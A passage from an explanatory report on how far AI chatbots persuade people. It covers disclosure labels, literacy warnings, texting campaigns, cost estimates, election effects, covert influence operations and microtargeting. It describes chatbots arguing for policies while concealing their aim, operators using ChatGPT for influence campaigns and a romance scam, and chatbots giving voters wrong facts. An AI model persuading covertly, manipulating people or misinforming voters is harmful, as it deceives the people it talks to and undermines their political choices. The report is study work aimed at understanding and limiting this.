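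Male-sounding and female-sounding voices were about equally persuasive overall. Female-sounding voices, but not male-sounding ones, did worse when they argued for positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes. According to Век, the result for female-sounding voices came from an exploratory analysis of separate groups, so it needs confirmation.

The experiment shows that AI can persuade people in short phone calls as well as in long written messages. Calls of two or three minutes changed people's answers, even though the model was much older than the one that beat the champion debaters. Because every caller was an AI, the experiment cannot show whether a human caller would have done better. It also does not show how many voters would stay on the line if an AI called them unannounced.

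### Do people resist once they know?

In many of these experiments, researchers hide either the fact that participants are dealing with an AI or the fact that it is meant to change their minds. If the AI's influence depended on this concealment, a label might remove most of the risk. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI.

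Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label in the week before the rule took effect. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies with facts and evidence while hiding its aim. All participants knew the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a card and a permanent banner with the EU's "AI-generated" label. The rest saw the label and read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

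Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 0–100 scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it afterwards, but it added little new information, since almost everyone in the group without a label also knew that they had talked to a chatbot. In that group, 30% falsely remembered seeing a label.

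Revealing the instructions roughly halved the shift, to 6.3 points. People who had read them argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, which gives a campaign a reason not to disclose its instructions. They did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label.

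Part of this reduction may come from the order to conceal the goal, because people have reason to distrust a campaign when they learn that it meant to hide its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they cannot say how much each one mattered. A campaign that stated its purpose from the start might lose less of its effect. Some participants may also have understated how much their views changed, because few people like to admit that a chatbot persuaded them once they have read its instructions.

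A warning can also work without revealing anything about the particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave Americans a paragraph to read just before they talked to an AI. The paragraph explained that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may select information to favour one side.

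In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some of them also learned which side the AI would take. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would take had no clear effect beyond that of the general warning.

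The reduction was about two points on a 0–100 scale. It looks larger as a percentage because the AI had not moved people very far. In the Grok experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, but that result alone does not quite rule out chance. The evidence that the warning works therefore comes mainly from the housing experiment and from combining the two experiments.

*Just the Facts* reports a different result for conspiracy theories. The researchers told 132 participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the same kind of conversation to another 131 as a debate. The AI was not detectably less effective at reducing belief in the theory in either group. The researchers had planned group sizes that would give them a good chance of detecting a halving of the effect, but they could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

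The topic may explain some of the difference. If the AI shows someone that a photograph behind a conspiracy theory is fake, knowing the AI's purpose doesn't make the evidence any weaker. On a question such as how many new homes a neighbourhood should have, both sides usually have decent arguments, so knowing that the AI will present only one side is a good reason to discount what it says. In *Just the Facts*, the effect fell substantially only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Orchinik and Rand also caution that their warning may work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes.

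Knowing about a commercial motive may matter less when people have little to lose. This would fit the e-book experiment, where a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not clearly reduce how often people chose a promoted book.

All of these tests kept people in the conversation after the warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two exchanges, and Orchinik and Rand required three. In a real campaign, people who learn that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can close the window, so disclosure might reduce its influence by more than half. But someone who sees the same notice every day may stop reading it. An operator that wants covert influence also will not publish its instructions unless forced to.

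A general warning does not depend on the operator's honesty, so a school or public broadcaster could give it to people who will later use a chatbot like Kalla's. But Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning moments before the conversation, when it was plainly relevant, and the experiments do not show whether it would still help a month later. They also do not show whether it makes people better at telling slanted answers from fair ones. The warning did not significantly reduce participants' overall trust in AI, but people who learn to discount a chatbot's political arguments may discount the accurate ones too.

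## How much of a laboratory effect remains after reach and attention are counted?

Persuasion experiments measure effects only on people who have already agreed to talk. A campaign has to find its listeners, and most of the people it contacts never answer. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder for AI than persuading them.

### Three numbers to multiply

The average shift in a target population is roughly:

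share of people who engage × average effect per conversation × share of the effect that remains at the decision

The share who engage is the fraction of the target population that has a conversation much like the one in the experiment. The effect per conversation is how far those people move, on average, compared with similar people who didn't have one. The share that remains is the fraction of that movement left when they vote or buy.

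Laboratory studies measure the effect per conversation well, at least for people who sign up for surveys. A few also contact participants again to measure how much of the effect remains. Laboratory studies can't measure engagement, because they pay participants to engage. Kalla's eight-week experiment measured all three factors multiplied together, which is more realistic but doesn't show which of them was small.

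Suppose a campaign texts 1,000,000 people. If 1.7% reply and 15% of those stay for a proper conversation, the AI talks to 2,550 people. If it moves them by an average of 10 points on a 0–100 scale, about the usual effect in the 2025 *Science* study, the average across everyone texted is 0.026 points. If only 14% of the effect remains when people make their decision, as in the follow-up of the expert contests, that average falls to 0.004 points. The 10-point laboratory effect is about 400 times the first average and 2,800 times the second.

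### What texting campaigns reported in 2026

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms used AI chatbots to text voters. CBS News describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, Ace Parsi, who did so despite calling himself "personally pretty against AI." Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Most figures on how many people answer come from the companies and groups involved, which do not all count the same thing.

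NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* has the most useful figures, which come from Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting. About 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If that counts both sides, ten texts are about five exchanges, close to the six in a typical conversation with Hackenburg and colleagues' AI. So about 0.5% to 2% of everyone texted exchange ten or more texts, which is two to eight times the share in the illustration.

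The firm also said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1% of the number of texts. That is well below a 5% response rate, so either a "conversation" means more than a single reply, or the firm texted many people several times.

Other campaigns reported fewer replies. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that just over 10,000 responded, which is about 0.9%. A response can be a serious question, an insult or a request to stop.

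A campaign that sent nearly 71,000 texts had a 2% response rate, or about 1,400 responses, according to company figures published by CMOtech US. Nearly 14% of "those who engaged" became donors, and the campaign received 115 contributions. If each donor gave once, about 820 people had engaged, more than half of those who responded. At Vector Political, only 10% to 20% of responders reached ten texts, so this campaign must have used a much looser definition of engagement than reaching ten texts.

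A reply rate of 1.7% is therefore realistic, and 15% is in the middle of Vector Political's range for long exchanges. None of these figures shows whether anyone changed their mind.

### When people start the conversation

Engagement is much higher if people go to a chatbot themselves. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. In the poll reported in CaucusAI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, only 15% said they were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates, and 58% said very unlikely. But 62% expected to use Google Search, which often puts an AI summary above its results.

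The table applies the formula to these cases. Shifts are in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Case | Share who engage | Effect per conversation | Average shift straight afterwards | Average shift if 14% remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration | 0.255% | 10 | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| Vector Political's highest figures | 2% | 10 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Everyone likely to ask a chatbot about candidates | 15% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
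| The same people, with less persuasive answers | 15% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

A shift of 1.5 points across a whole electorate would be serious, but a chatbot would have to argue for the same side with every user who asked about the election, as effectively as in an experiment. Most people who ask about a candidate want an answer and may leave once they have it. The last row may be closer to the effect of a slanted answer, though nobody has measured that figure. But people probably look up candidates shortly before they vote, so more than 14% of the effect might remain.

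The company that runs a chatbot controls what it tells people, so a campaign can't gain this kind of influence just by sending more texts. If rival chatbots leaned in different directions, some of their effects would cancel out.

### When conversations are repeated

How much repeated conversations add depends on how the effects fade. Suppose someone talks to a persuasive AI every month, each conversation moves them by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, roughly as in the *Science* study. The total just after each conversation climbs from 10 points to 14 and then 15.6, and never passes 16.7. A single conversation the day before the vote would achieve 10 of those points, so under these conditions a campaign would gain more from timing than from months of contact.

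But if the effect shrank to 40% of its size each month, 1% would be left after five months. Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14% left after five to ten months, so some of the change may be close to permanent. If each conversation left 1.4 points that never faded, ten conversations would leave 14 points, more than the peak effect of a single conversation. Both calculations assume that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. It might work better, because the person has come to trust the AI, or worse, because they have heard the arguments before.

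The same uncertainty exists in research on older media. According to Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) in *Dynamic Persuasion*, researchers and pundits generally accept that the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure but accumulate over many. Baum and colleagues treat accumulation as an assumption that needs testing, since it would make repeated exposure more worrying than single experiments suggest.

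### What a persuaded voter costs

In their 2025 framework, Chen and colleagues included the cost of attention and estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter (up to $74 in the preprint), compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. A "persuaded voter" means one additional person who supports a policy in a survey about five weeks later. The researchers call these people votes but did not observe anyone voting.

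Chen and colleagues started their estimate from a survey experiment on college tuition for illegal immigrants. A chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. Their estimate uses the 5-point figure for both.

The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, which is unrelated to the 14% that remained in the expert contests. Answers ranged from 1% to 60%, and the researchers used 1% because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. One percent of a 5-point effect is one person persuaded per 2,000 views. At $50 per 1,000 views, persuading one person costs $100.

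The researchers recruited people to talk to the chatbot. Ads on Meta, which owns Facebook, cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.68 per conversation including the cost of the AI. If one conversation in 20 persuades someone, each persuaded voter costs about $74. Offering people a $1 gift card reduced this to $53, and recruiting from the survey panel Prolific reduced it to $48.

A conversation on Meta counted if the person sent at least one message. Of the 102 people who did so in the gift-card test, 73 sent a second message. Counting only those 73 raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73.

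The ranking of chatbots above ads depends on assuming that ads lose 99% of their survey effect in the real world and that chatbots lose none. There is some reason to discount ads more heavily, since people have to pay attention to type a message but can let a video play without watching it. But the transcripts suggested that people recruited through Meta were less persuadable, or less willing to engage, than survey participants, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect.

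The price of an ad also matters. Google's own data gave $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, far below the $50 that practitioners reported from the 2024 election. Changing only the assumptions about ads gives these costs per persuaded voter:

| Share of survey effect that ads keep | At $50 per 1,000 views | At Google's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest expert estimate) | $100 | $5.40–$16.20 |
| 14% (median) | $7.14 | $0.39–$1.16 |
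| 60% (highest) | $1.67 | $0.09–$0.27 |

At the higher price, ads are cheaper than the cheapest chatbot method if they keep a little over 2% of their survey effect. If ads cost $100 per persuaded voter, the chatbot has to keep at least 48% of its own effect to match them, even with recruits from Prolific. The framework shows what a campaign would need to find out, but the $48–75 range is weak evidence that chatbots are more cost-effective.

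PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* raises the possibility that participants trusted the AI as neutral because it was part of a scientific study, and that people elsewhere would be more sceptical. The chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it told people it was human or an AI, but this evidence is limited because everyone knew they were in a study.

Better models change the estimate less than these assumptions do. In the later comparison by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots raised support for the same tuition policy by 20.3 points, compared with about 13 points for earlier ones. If the same proportion of the effect lasted five weeks, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, to between $31 and $47.

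Recruiting enough people is also difficult. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, and a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the gift-card ad, and only 0.9% sent the chatbot two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. The chatbot and the YouTube ads have almost the same average effect per person reached, 0.044 and 0.05 percentage points, because so few people who see the Meta ad start a conversation.

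### Exposure varies more than persuasiveness

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has focused too much on how much a message persuades each person who sees it, when its total impact also depends on how many people see it. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about their own results, writing that exposure tends to vary far more across digital content than persuasiveness per exposure does.

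In their experiments, persuasiveness varied within a narrow range. Unprepared members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points and the AI by about 13, a factor of less than three. Reach can vary far more, since one online post may reach a few hundred people and another several million. In the texting illustration, replacing a persuader worth 10 points with one worth 13 raises the average shift from 0.026 to 0.033 points. Keeping the 10-point persuader and doubling the reply rate instead raises it to 0.051.

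If a new model scores higher in conversations that participants are paid to have, a developer learns only a little about whether it makes mass persuasion easier. The model's ability to write an opening message that people answer, or to keep them talking when they are free to leave, might matter more, but most persuasion tests don't measure either.

### Could cheap AI get around the limit on attention?

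AI lets a campaign answer everyone who replies. Tom Carroll, who runs the texting company Convos, told NPR that the company's system responds within 30 seconds in any language. A campaign that relies on volunteers may not have enough of them to hold 2,550 long conversations, let alone 25,000.

But once AI has replaced the volunteers, making the AI cheaper barely lowers the cost of a conversation. In Chen and colleagues' Meta test, each conversation cost $3.68, of which the AI accounted for about five cents, so a free model would have reduced the cost by little more than 1%. Nearly all the rest was spent on finding someone willing to talk.

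Cheap texting may even reduce the attention voters give each message. NPR spoke to a woman in Cleveland who receives up to five political texts a day, which leave her "super, super annoyed" at best. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said political texting worked until campaigns overused it. If every campaign can talk to every voter, each voter will have more messages to ignore, and reply rates may be lower in later elections than in 2026.

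Habitual chatbot use is a stronger reason to expect the limit to loosen. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, and nobody has to buy an ad to start those conversations. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat through mass persuasion, but expected the risk to grow as chatbot use increased. They also expected chatbots to become more persuasive as people came to trust them and feel a personal bond with them.

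The small effect in Kalla's experiment is a reason for caution. But someone who has relied on the same assistant for years and asks it how to vote gives it both attention and trust, and no published experiment has tested how much it could sway them.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula treats everyone who does not have a full conversation as unaffected. In the illustration, 14,450 people reply but soon stop. If each of them moved by one point, the average shift would rise by more than half. The opening text may also affect people who never reply. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes research suggesting that ordinary texts have a small effect on turnout. An effect of 0.03 points on the 983,000 people who do not reply would exceed the combined effect of all the full conversations.

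It also treats engagement and persuasion as separate, though both depend on the person. If a campaign's own supporters are the most likely to answer its texts, many of the AI's conversations will be with people who already mostly agree, and the laboratory effect will be larger than the real one.

If opposing campaigns reach the same voters with equally persuasive AI, the two effects may cancel, but each campaign might still have to pay for the technology to avoid falling behind. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that in such a contest power could shift to the companies that build the models, because they can decide which positions their models will generate arguments for.

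People also talk to one another. If each of the 2,550 people in the illustration moved five friends by one point, the total effect would be 50% larger. A widely shared post could increase it much more, while sceptical friends could talk people out of their new opinion.

Finally, an average effect of 0.026 points can still change the result of a very close election. If the 10 points were a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people voting for a candidate, the 2,550 conversations would produce 255 extra votes. That would fall to about 36 if only 14% of the effect lasted until polling day. Each voter who switches from the opponent changes the margin by two, so 255 switches would overturn a lead of 500. Very few races with a million voters are that close, and the campaign would need to know in advance which ones.

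## Has AI persuasion changed elections or public debate?

The clearest sign that AI might swing an election comes from experiments with voters before real elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran them before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and published them in *Nature* in December 2025 as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates, then measured how far people's preferences moved on a 0–100 scale.

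About 2,300 Americans took part in an experiment roughly two months before the 2024 US presidential election. The AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), the AI moved supporters of the other side by about 10 points. The effect was probably smaller in the US because Americans had already been arguing about Trump for nine years.

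Tadepalli describes these effects as several times larger than those of typical political ads. The shift towards Harris was about four times the effect that researchers measured for ads in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, but the shift towards Trump was only about one and a half times that effect.

### What campaigns achieved before AI

Earlier research gives reason to doubt that such shifts would last until election day. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own to measure the effects of real campaigns' letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and ads. In the existing studies, contact during the last two months of a general election changed the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points (confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Kalla and Broockman treat this effect as zero,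 though they had less evidence on television and online ads than on other kinds of contact.

Inattention cannot fully explain this result, because canvassers in Kalla and Broockman's own nine experiments spoke to voters face to face, and the average effect was still zero. They argue that by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard most of what they care to remember, and party labels tell them which side to support. Contact worked better where there were no party labels, moving votes on ballot measures by 3.2 points on average. Most AI persuasion experiments ask about a single policy, which is more like a ballot measure than a choice between a Democrat and a Republican. If Kalla and Broockman are right, AI should have more influence over referendums and primaries than over general elections.

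Ordinary campaigning can also look effective at first when it happens long before an election. The immediate effect of contacting voters more than two months before a general election averaged 2.1 points, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.5. In the two studies that measured again later, the effect had disappeared. The American AI experiment took place about that far from the vote and also measured preferences immediately, though its results are on a different scale and so are not directly comparable.

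One notable exception was Working America, a canvassing organisation that ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which voters it could persuade, and then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters from polls and intuition, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman. A better persuader could therefore have an effect in a general election if it found the voters it could persuade.

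### AI in the 2026 midterms

US campaigns spent virtually nothing on AI-made ads in the previous election cycle, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). By the end of the 2026 campaign, they had spent at least $187 million. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, reported in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) that it had found 33 such ads by May and 164 by early September. By late October the count was 220, and Republican-affiliated sponsors accounted for 88% of the spending, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026).

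The true totals are higher. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, and many states do not require one. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, project co-director Michael Franz says the researchers catch obvious fakes but miss subtler uses. One obvious fake, from the race for governor of Maine, showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. PolitiFact examined fake clips of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, reading aloud posts he had actually written.

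These ads are a poor test of the laboratory findings, because AI may only supply the pictures, while the campaign chooses the message and the viewer cannot reply. AI-made ads were also a small part of political advertising. Spending on all political ads had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). The $187 million for AI-made ads is only about 6% of that total, which was still rising.

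Chatbots that text voters are closer to what researchers have tested, but few people answered them and fewer stayed to talk. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who went to chatbots themselves, asking them to research their ballot and even to decide whom they should vote for. McQue reports that chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong. Chatbots could therefore have influenced votes in 2026, but these reports do not measure how many votes the chatbots changed.

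### What polling errors can reveal

Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed minds, the party that used them most should have gained from a late swing that the polls partly missed. Republicans did most of the AI advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Campaigns also acknowledged that their AI ads had not been very effective. Tadepalli concludes that AI persuasion does not appear to be what moved voters in 2026.

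This inference is flawed because Republicans led not only in AI ads but in advertising overall. In Senate races between 28 September and 11 October, advertisers spent $267 million for Republicans and $196 million for Democrats, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). If the extra money did not save Republican candidates, that may be evidence about advertising in general more than about AI. Voters were also worried about the cost of living, and the Republican president's approval was low. Republicans could have lost badly even if the ads helped them slightly.

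Polling error is also a crude way to measure persuasion. An ad that changed minds in August would already have affected the October polls, so the error could reveal only very late changes. Polls also go wrong because some kinds of voters rarely answer them and pollsters have to guess who will turn out.

Suppose the AI ads won over one voter in 800, in line with Kalla and Broockman's best guess for campaign contact. If all those people would otherwise have voted for the Democrat, the gap between the parties would have changed by a quarter of a percentage point. Nobody could detect so small a change given a four-point polling error.

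Even in a randomised experiment, a small effect of AI persuasion on votes would be hard to detect. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, researchers would need about 39,000 voters per group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point effect on the vote. To detect an effect on one voter in 800, they would need about 2.5 million per group.

The midterm results are evidence against very large effects. If AI ads had moved most voters by 10 points, as chatbots moved people in the Canadian and Polish experiments, the party that bought most of the ads would probably not have lost so heavily. The results are still compatible with either no effect or one large enough to decide a few close races.

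### How far covert operations spread

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. It grades many of these operations on a six-point scale from *The Breakout Scale*. Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, devised the scale to compare operations while they are still under way.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
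| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat its material |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

Tadepalli calls AI-powered operations "hilariously" ineffective and points out that none of the five in OpenAI's first report scored above 2. That was a fair description of operations in 2024, but several in the 2026 reports spread further.

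| Report in 2026 | Operation | Category |
|---|---|---|
| February | Articles and comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Low 4 |
| February | Articles on African news sites that praised Russia, many under a fake academic's name | Low 4 |
| February | Posts for Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X | High 3 |
| June | Two China-linked campaigns, one about US data centres and one about tariffs and technology | 1 and 2 |
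| August | Promotion of a supposed research institute by accounts in Russia | Low 3 |
| October | Russian operation in Latin America | 5 |
| October | Fake journalists run by Iranian accounts | 4 |

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the February ratings, its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives the August rating, and Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) gives the October ratings. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) puts the campaign about tariffs and technology in Category 1, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI rated the two June campaigns 1 and 2. CyberScoop also notes that OpenAI has a commercial interest in data centres. This gave OpenAI a reason to exaggerate these campaigns, which makes its low ratings of them more credible.

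### How much of the spread was due to AI?

The newest report, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers the two October cases. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operation reached further than any other OpenAI had seen. Its operatives said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Polish outlet reported on one of these events, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

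The Russian operation described in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) had real influence on public debate, but AI contributed little to it. The operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. They also used AI to create some fake material, but this was a minority of the workload. They ran a sham research centre in Latin America, and much of its published work came from local employees who did not know they were working for Russians.

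AI mattered more to the Iranian operation, which used it to pitch and polish long articles by seven invented authors. Small outlets around the world published almost 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do this a few years ago. The articles were good enough to get past editors, though one of the sites, Daily Kos, lets anyone post in its community section without review. Their publication does not show whether they changed any reader's mind.

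The Breakout Scale grades how far material spreads, not whether it changes elections or public debate, so its grades can be misleading as a measure of influence. The campaign for the alleged cult leader reached Category 4 because regional news sites in Argentina ran some of its articles, even though its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but the operation stayed in Category 3 because OpenAI did not see mainstream outlets repeat its material.

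The Rybar case allows a rough comparison between the effects of a post's text and of the account that posted it. A user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed post had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The most-viewed post had more than 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed, but only about four times as many views per follower. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

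### Why real effects might not show

Tadepalli adds that he sees many bot accounts on X and no sign that they persuade anyone. He cites several hundred fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. But people notice clumsy accounts, while an effective one would look like an ordinary user, as the AI accounts in the Reddit experiment were meant to.

OpenAI also sees only part of what happens. In February it described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own computers, which OpenAI cannot monitor. The posts OpenAI traced had little impact, but it probably found only some of the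 campaign's posts.

Some operations do not try to reach a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns designed to go viral but works badly for those that build relationships or settle into a community. In one such case, OpenAI put the public part of an operation in Category 2 and said it lacked the evidence to assess the covert part. Hidden success is therefore most plausible for operations with a few chosen targets. An operation meant to sway a national electorate has to reach millions of people, which is hard to do without leaving traces.

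Tadepalli deliberately looks only at politics and social media, which leaves out fraud. OpenAI's February report describes a network in Cambodia that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The network used a flirtatious chatbot to draw Indonesian men into a fake dating service, and then people using ChatGPT pressed them for money. OpenAI could not verify the scammers' figures, and paid ads seem to have been important for finding victims. The case is still some evidence that AI can help persuade people to act against their interests outside a laboratory.

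Campaigns may also be slow to use the models' persuasive abilities. PolitiFact reported that AI did not play an outsized part in spreading misinformation in the 2024 US election, and a November 2025 study found that campaigns were still wary of generative AI because they feared a backlash from the media and the public. The experiment in which AI beat champion debaters appeared less than five months before the midterms, and only a few campaigns used chatbots to talk to voters. If campaigns use persuasive chatbots widely in 2028 and randomised tests still find no effect on votes, slow adoption will no longer be a good explanation.

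Rival efforts may also cancel out. One party bought nearly all the AI-made ads in 2026, so they can't have cancelled one another, but Democrats' ordinary ads may have offset them. This would hide an effect in the national result but not in a randomised experiment, because opponents do not know which voters are in the treatment group and cannot respond to them alone. Kalla and Broockman use this point to argue that cancellation does not explain the zero effects in their own data. Cancellation is more plausible for chatbots that people consult about their vote, since these may push different users in opposite directions.

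## Does tailoring messages to a person make AI more persuasive?

A campaign can use information about voters in different ways. It can choose whom to contact and send them all the same text. It can write different texts for different groups, such as extraverts and introverts. Or it can have an AI hold a separate conversation with each voter and draw on what that person has told it. People often call all of these microtargeting, but we can learn little about one from evidence about another.

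A campaign can gain votes by choosing whom to contact, even if it sends everyone the same message. Working America, the canvassing organisation, gained votes in 2016 by finding persuadable voters before it spent most of its effort. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) describes a field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect, but their effects on mobilisation differed between groups. AI can help a campaign choose whom to contact, but votes gained that way don't show that AI can write a better message for each voter.

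### How much tailoring can add

Tailoring a message helps only if people differ in what persuades them. In an invented example, a city wants support for a new bus line, and half its residents are parents. The city has one argument about the school run and another about commuting. Each argument's effect is measured in points on a 0–100 scale.

| What people receive | Effect on parents | Effect on others | Average |
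|---|---|---|---|
| School argument for everyone | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Commuting argument for everyone | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| The argument that suits their group | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| The argument that suits the other group | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Tailoring adds 1.5 points over the city's best single argument. A researcher who compared matched messages with mismatched ones would report a gain of 3.5 points, but no city would mismatch them on purpose. If the city puts 30% of each group in the wrong category, the average falls to about 8.5, and the advantage over the best single argument shrinks to less than half a point.

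The review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) concludes that microtargeted messages are rarely more effective than the single message that works best across the whole population.

### Ads matched to personality

The best-known evidence for tailoring predates chatbots. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* describes a 2017 study by Matz and others of more than 3.5 million Facebook users. The researchers predicted users' personalities, focusing on extraversion and openness to experience, and showed them matching ads. They recorded differences in what people bought and concluded that matched ads were more persuasive.

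However, Facebook did not assign people to the ads at random. An advertiser defines an audience, and the platform's software selects who in that audience sees each ad, favouring people it predicts will respond. The extraverts who saw the ad for extraverts may therefore have been keener shoppers than the extraverts who saw the other ad. If so, the matched ad would have sold more even if its wording made no difference. Millions of participants don't solve this problem, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not bias. The result may still interest advertisers, who buy the platform's selection along with the ad, but it can't show how much the tailored wording contributed.

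*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments, with 1,788 participants in total, in which GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote the tailored messages. In one, the model wrote an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", and more extraverted people tended to prefer the first. Of the 33 effects tested, 20 were significant in the expected direction.

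Most of these comparisons, including the one behind the 3.5-point gain in the bus example, set a matched ad against a mismatched one. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether matching helped or mismatching hurt.

Only their last experiment compared personalised ads with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people, each based on the trait on which that person differed most from the average. People whose first ad for a weekend in Rome was personalised were willing to pay $117 more than those who saw a generic ad first, though the confidence interval was wide, at roughly $5 to $230. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both ads, the difference was $58. For Nike trainers, they found no clear difference in either comparison.

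The generic ads may also have been easy to beat. The researchers asked ChatGPT for "a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome" without asking it to be as persuasive as possible. In the published examples, the personalised Rome ads are about 95 to 120 words long and the generic one is about 70, so some of the gain may have come from the extra detail. No participants actually bought a trip, and across the experiments matching affected ratings of the ads more than it affected what people said they would pay.

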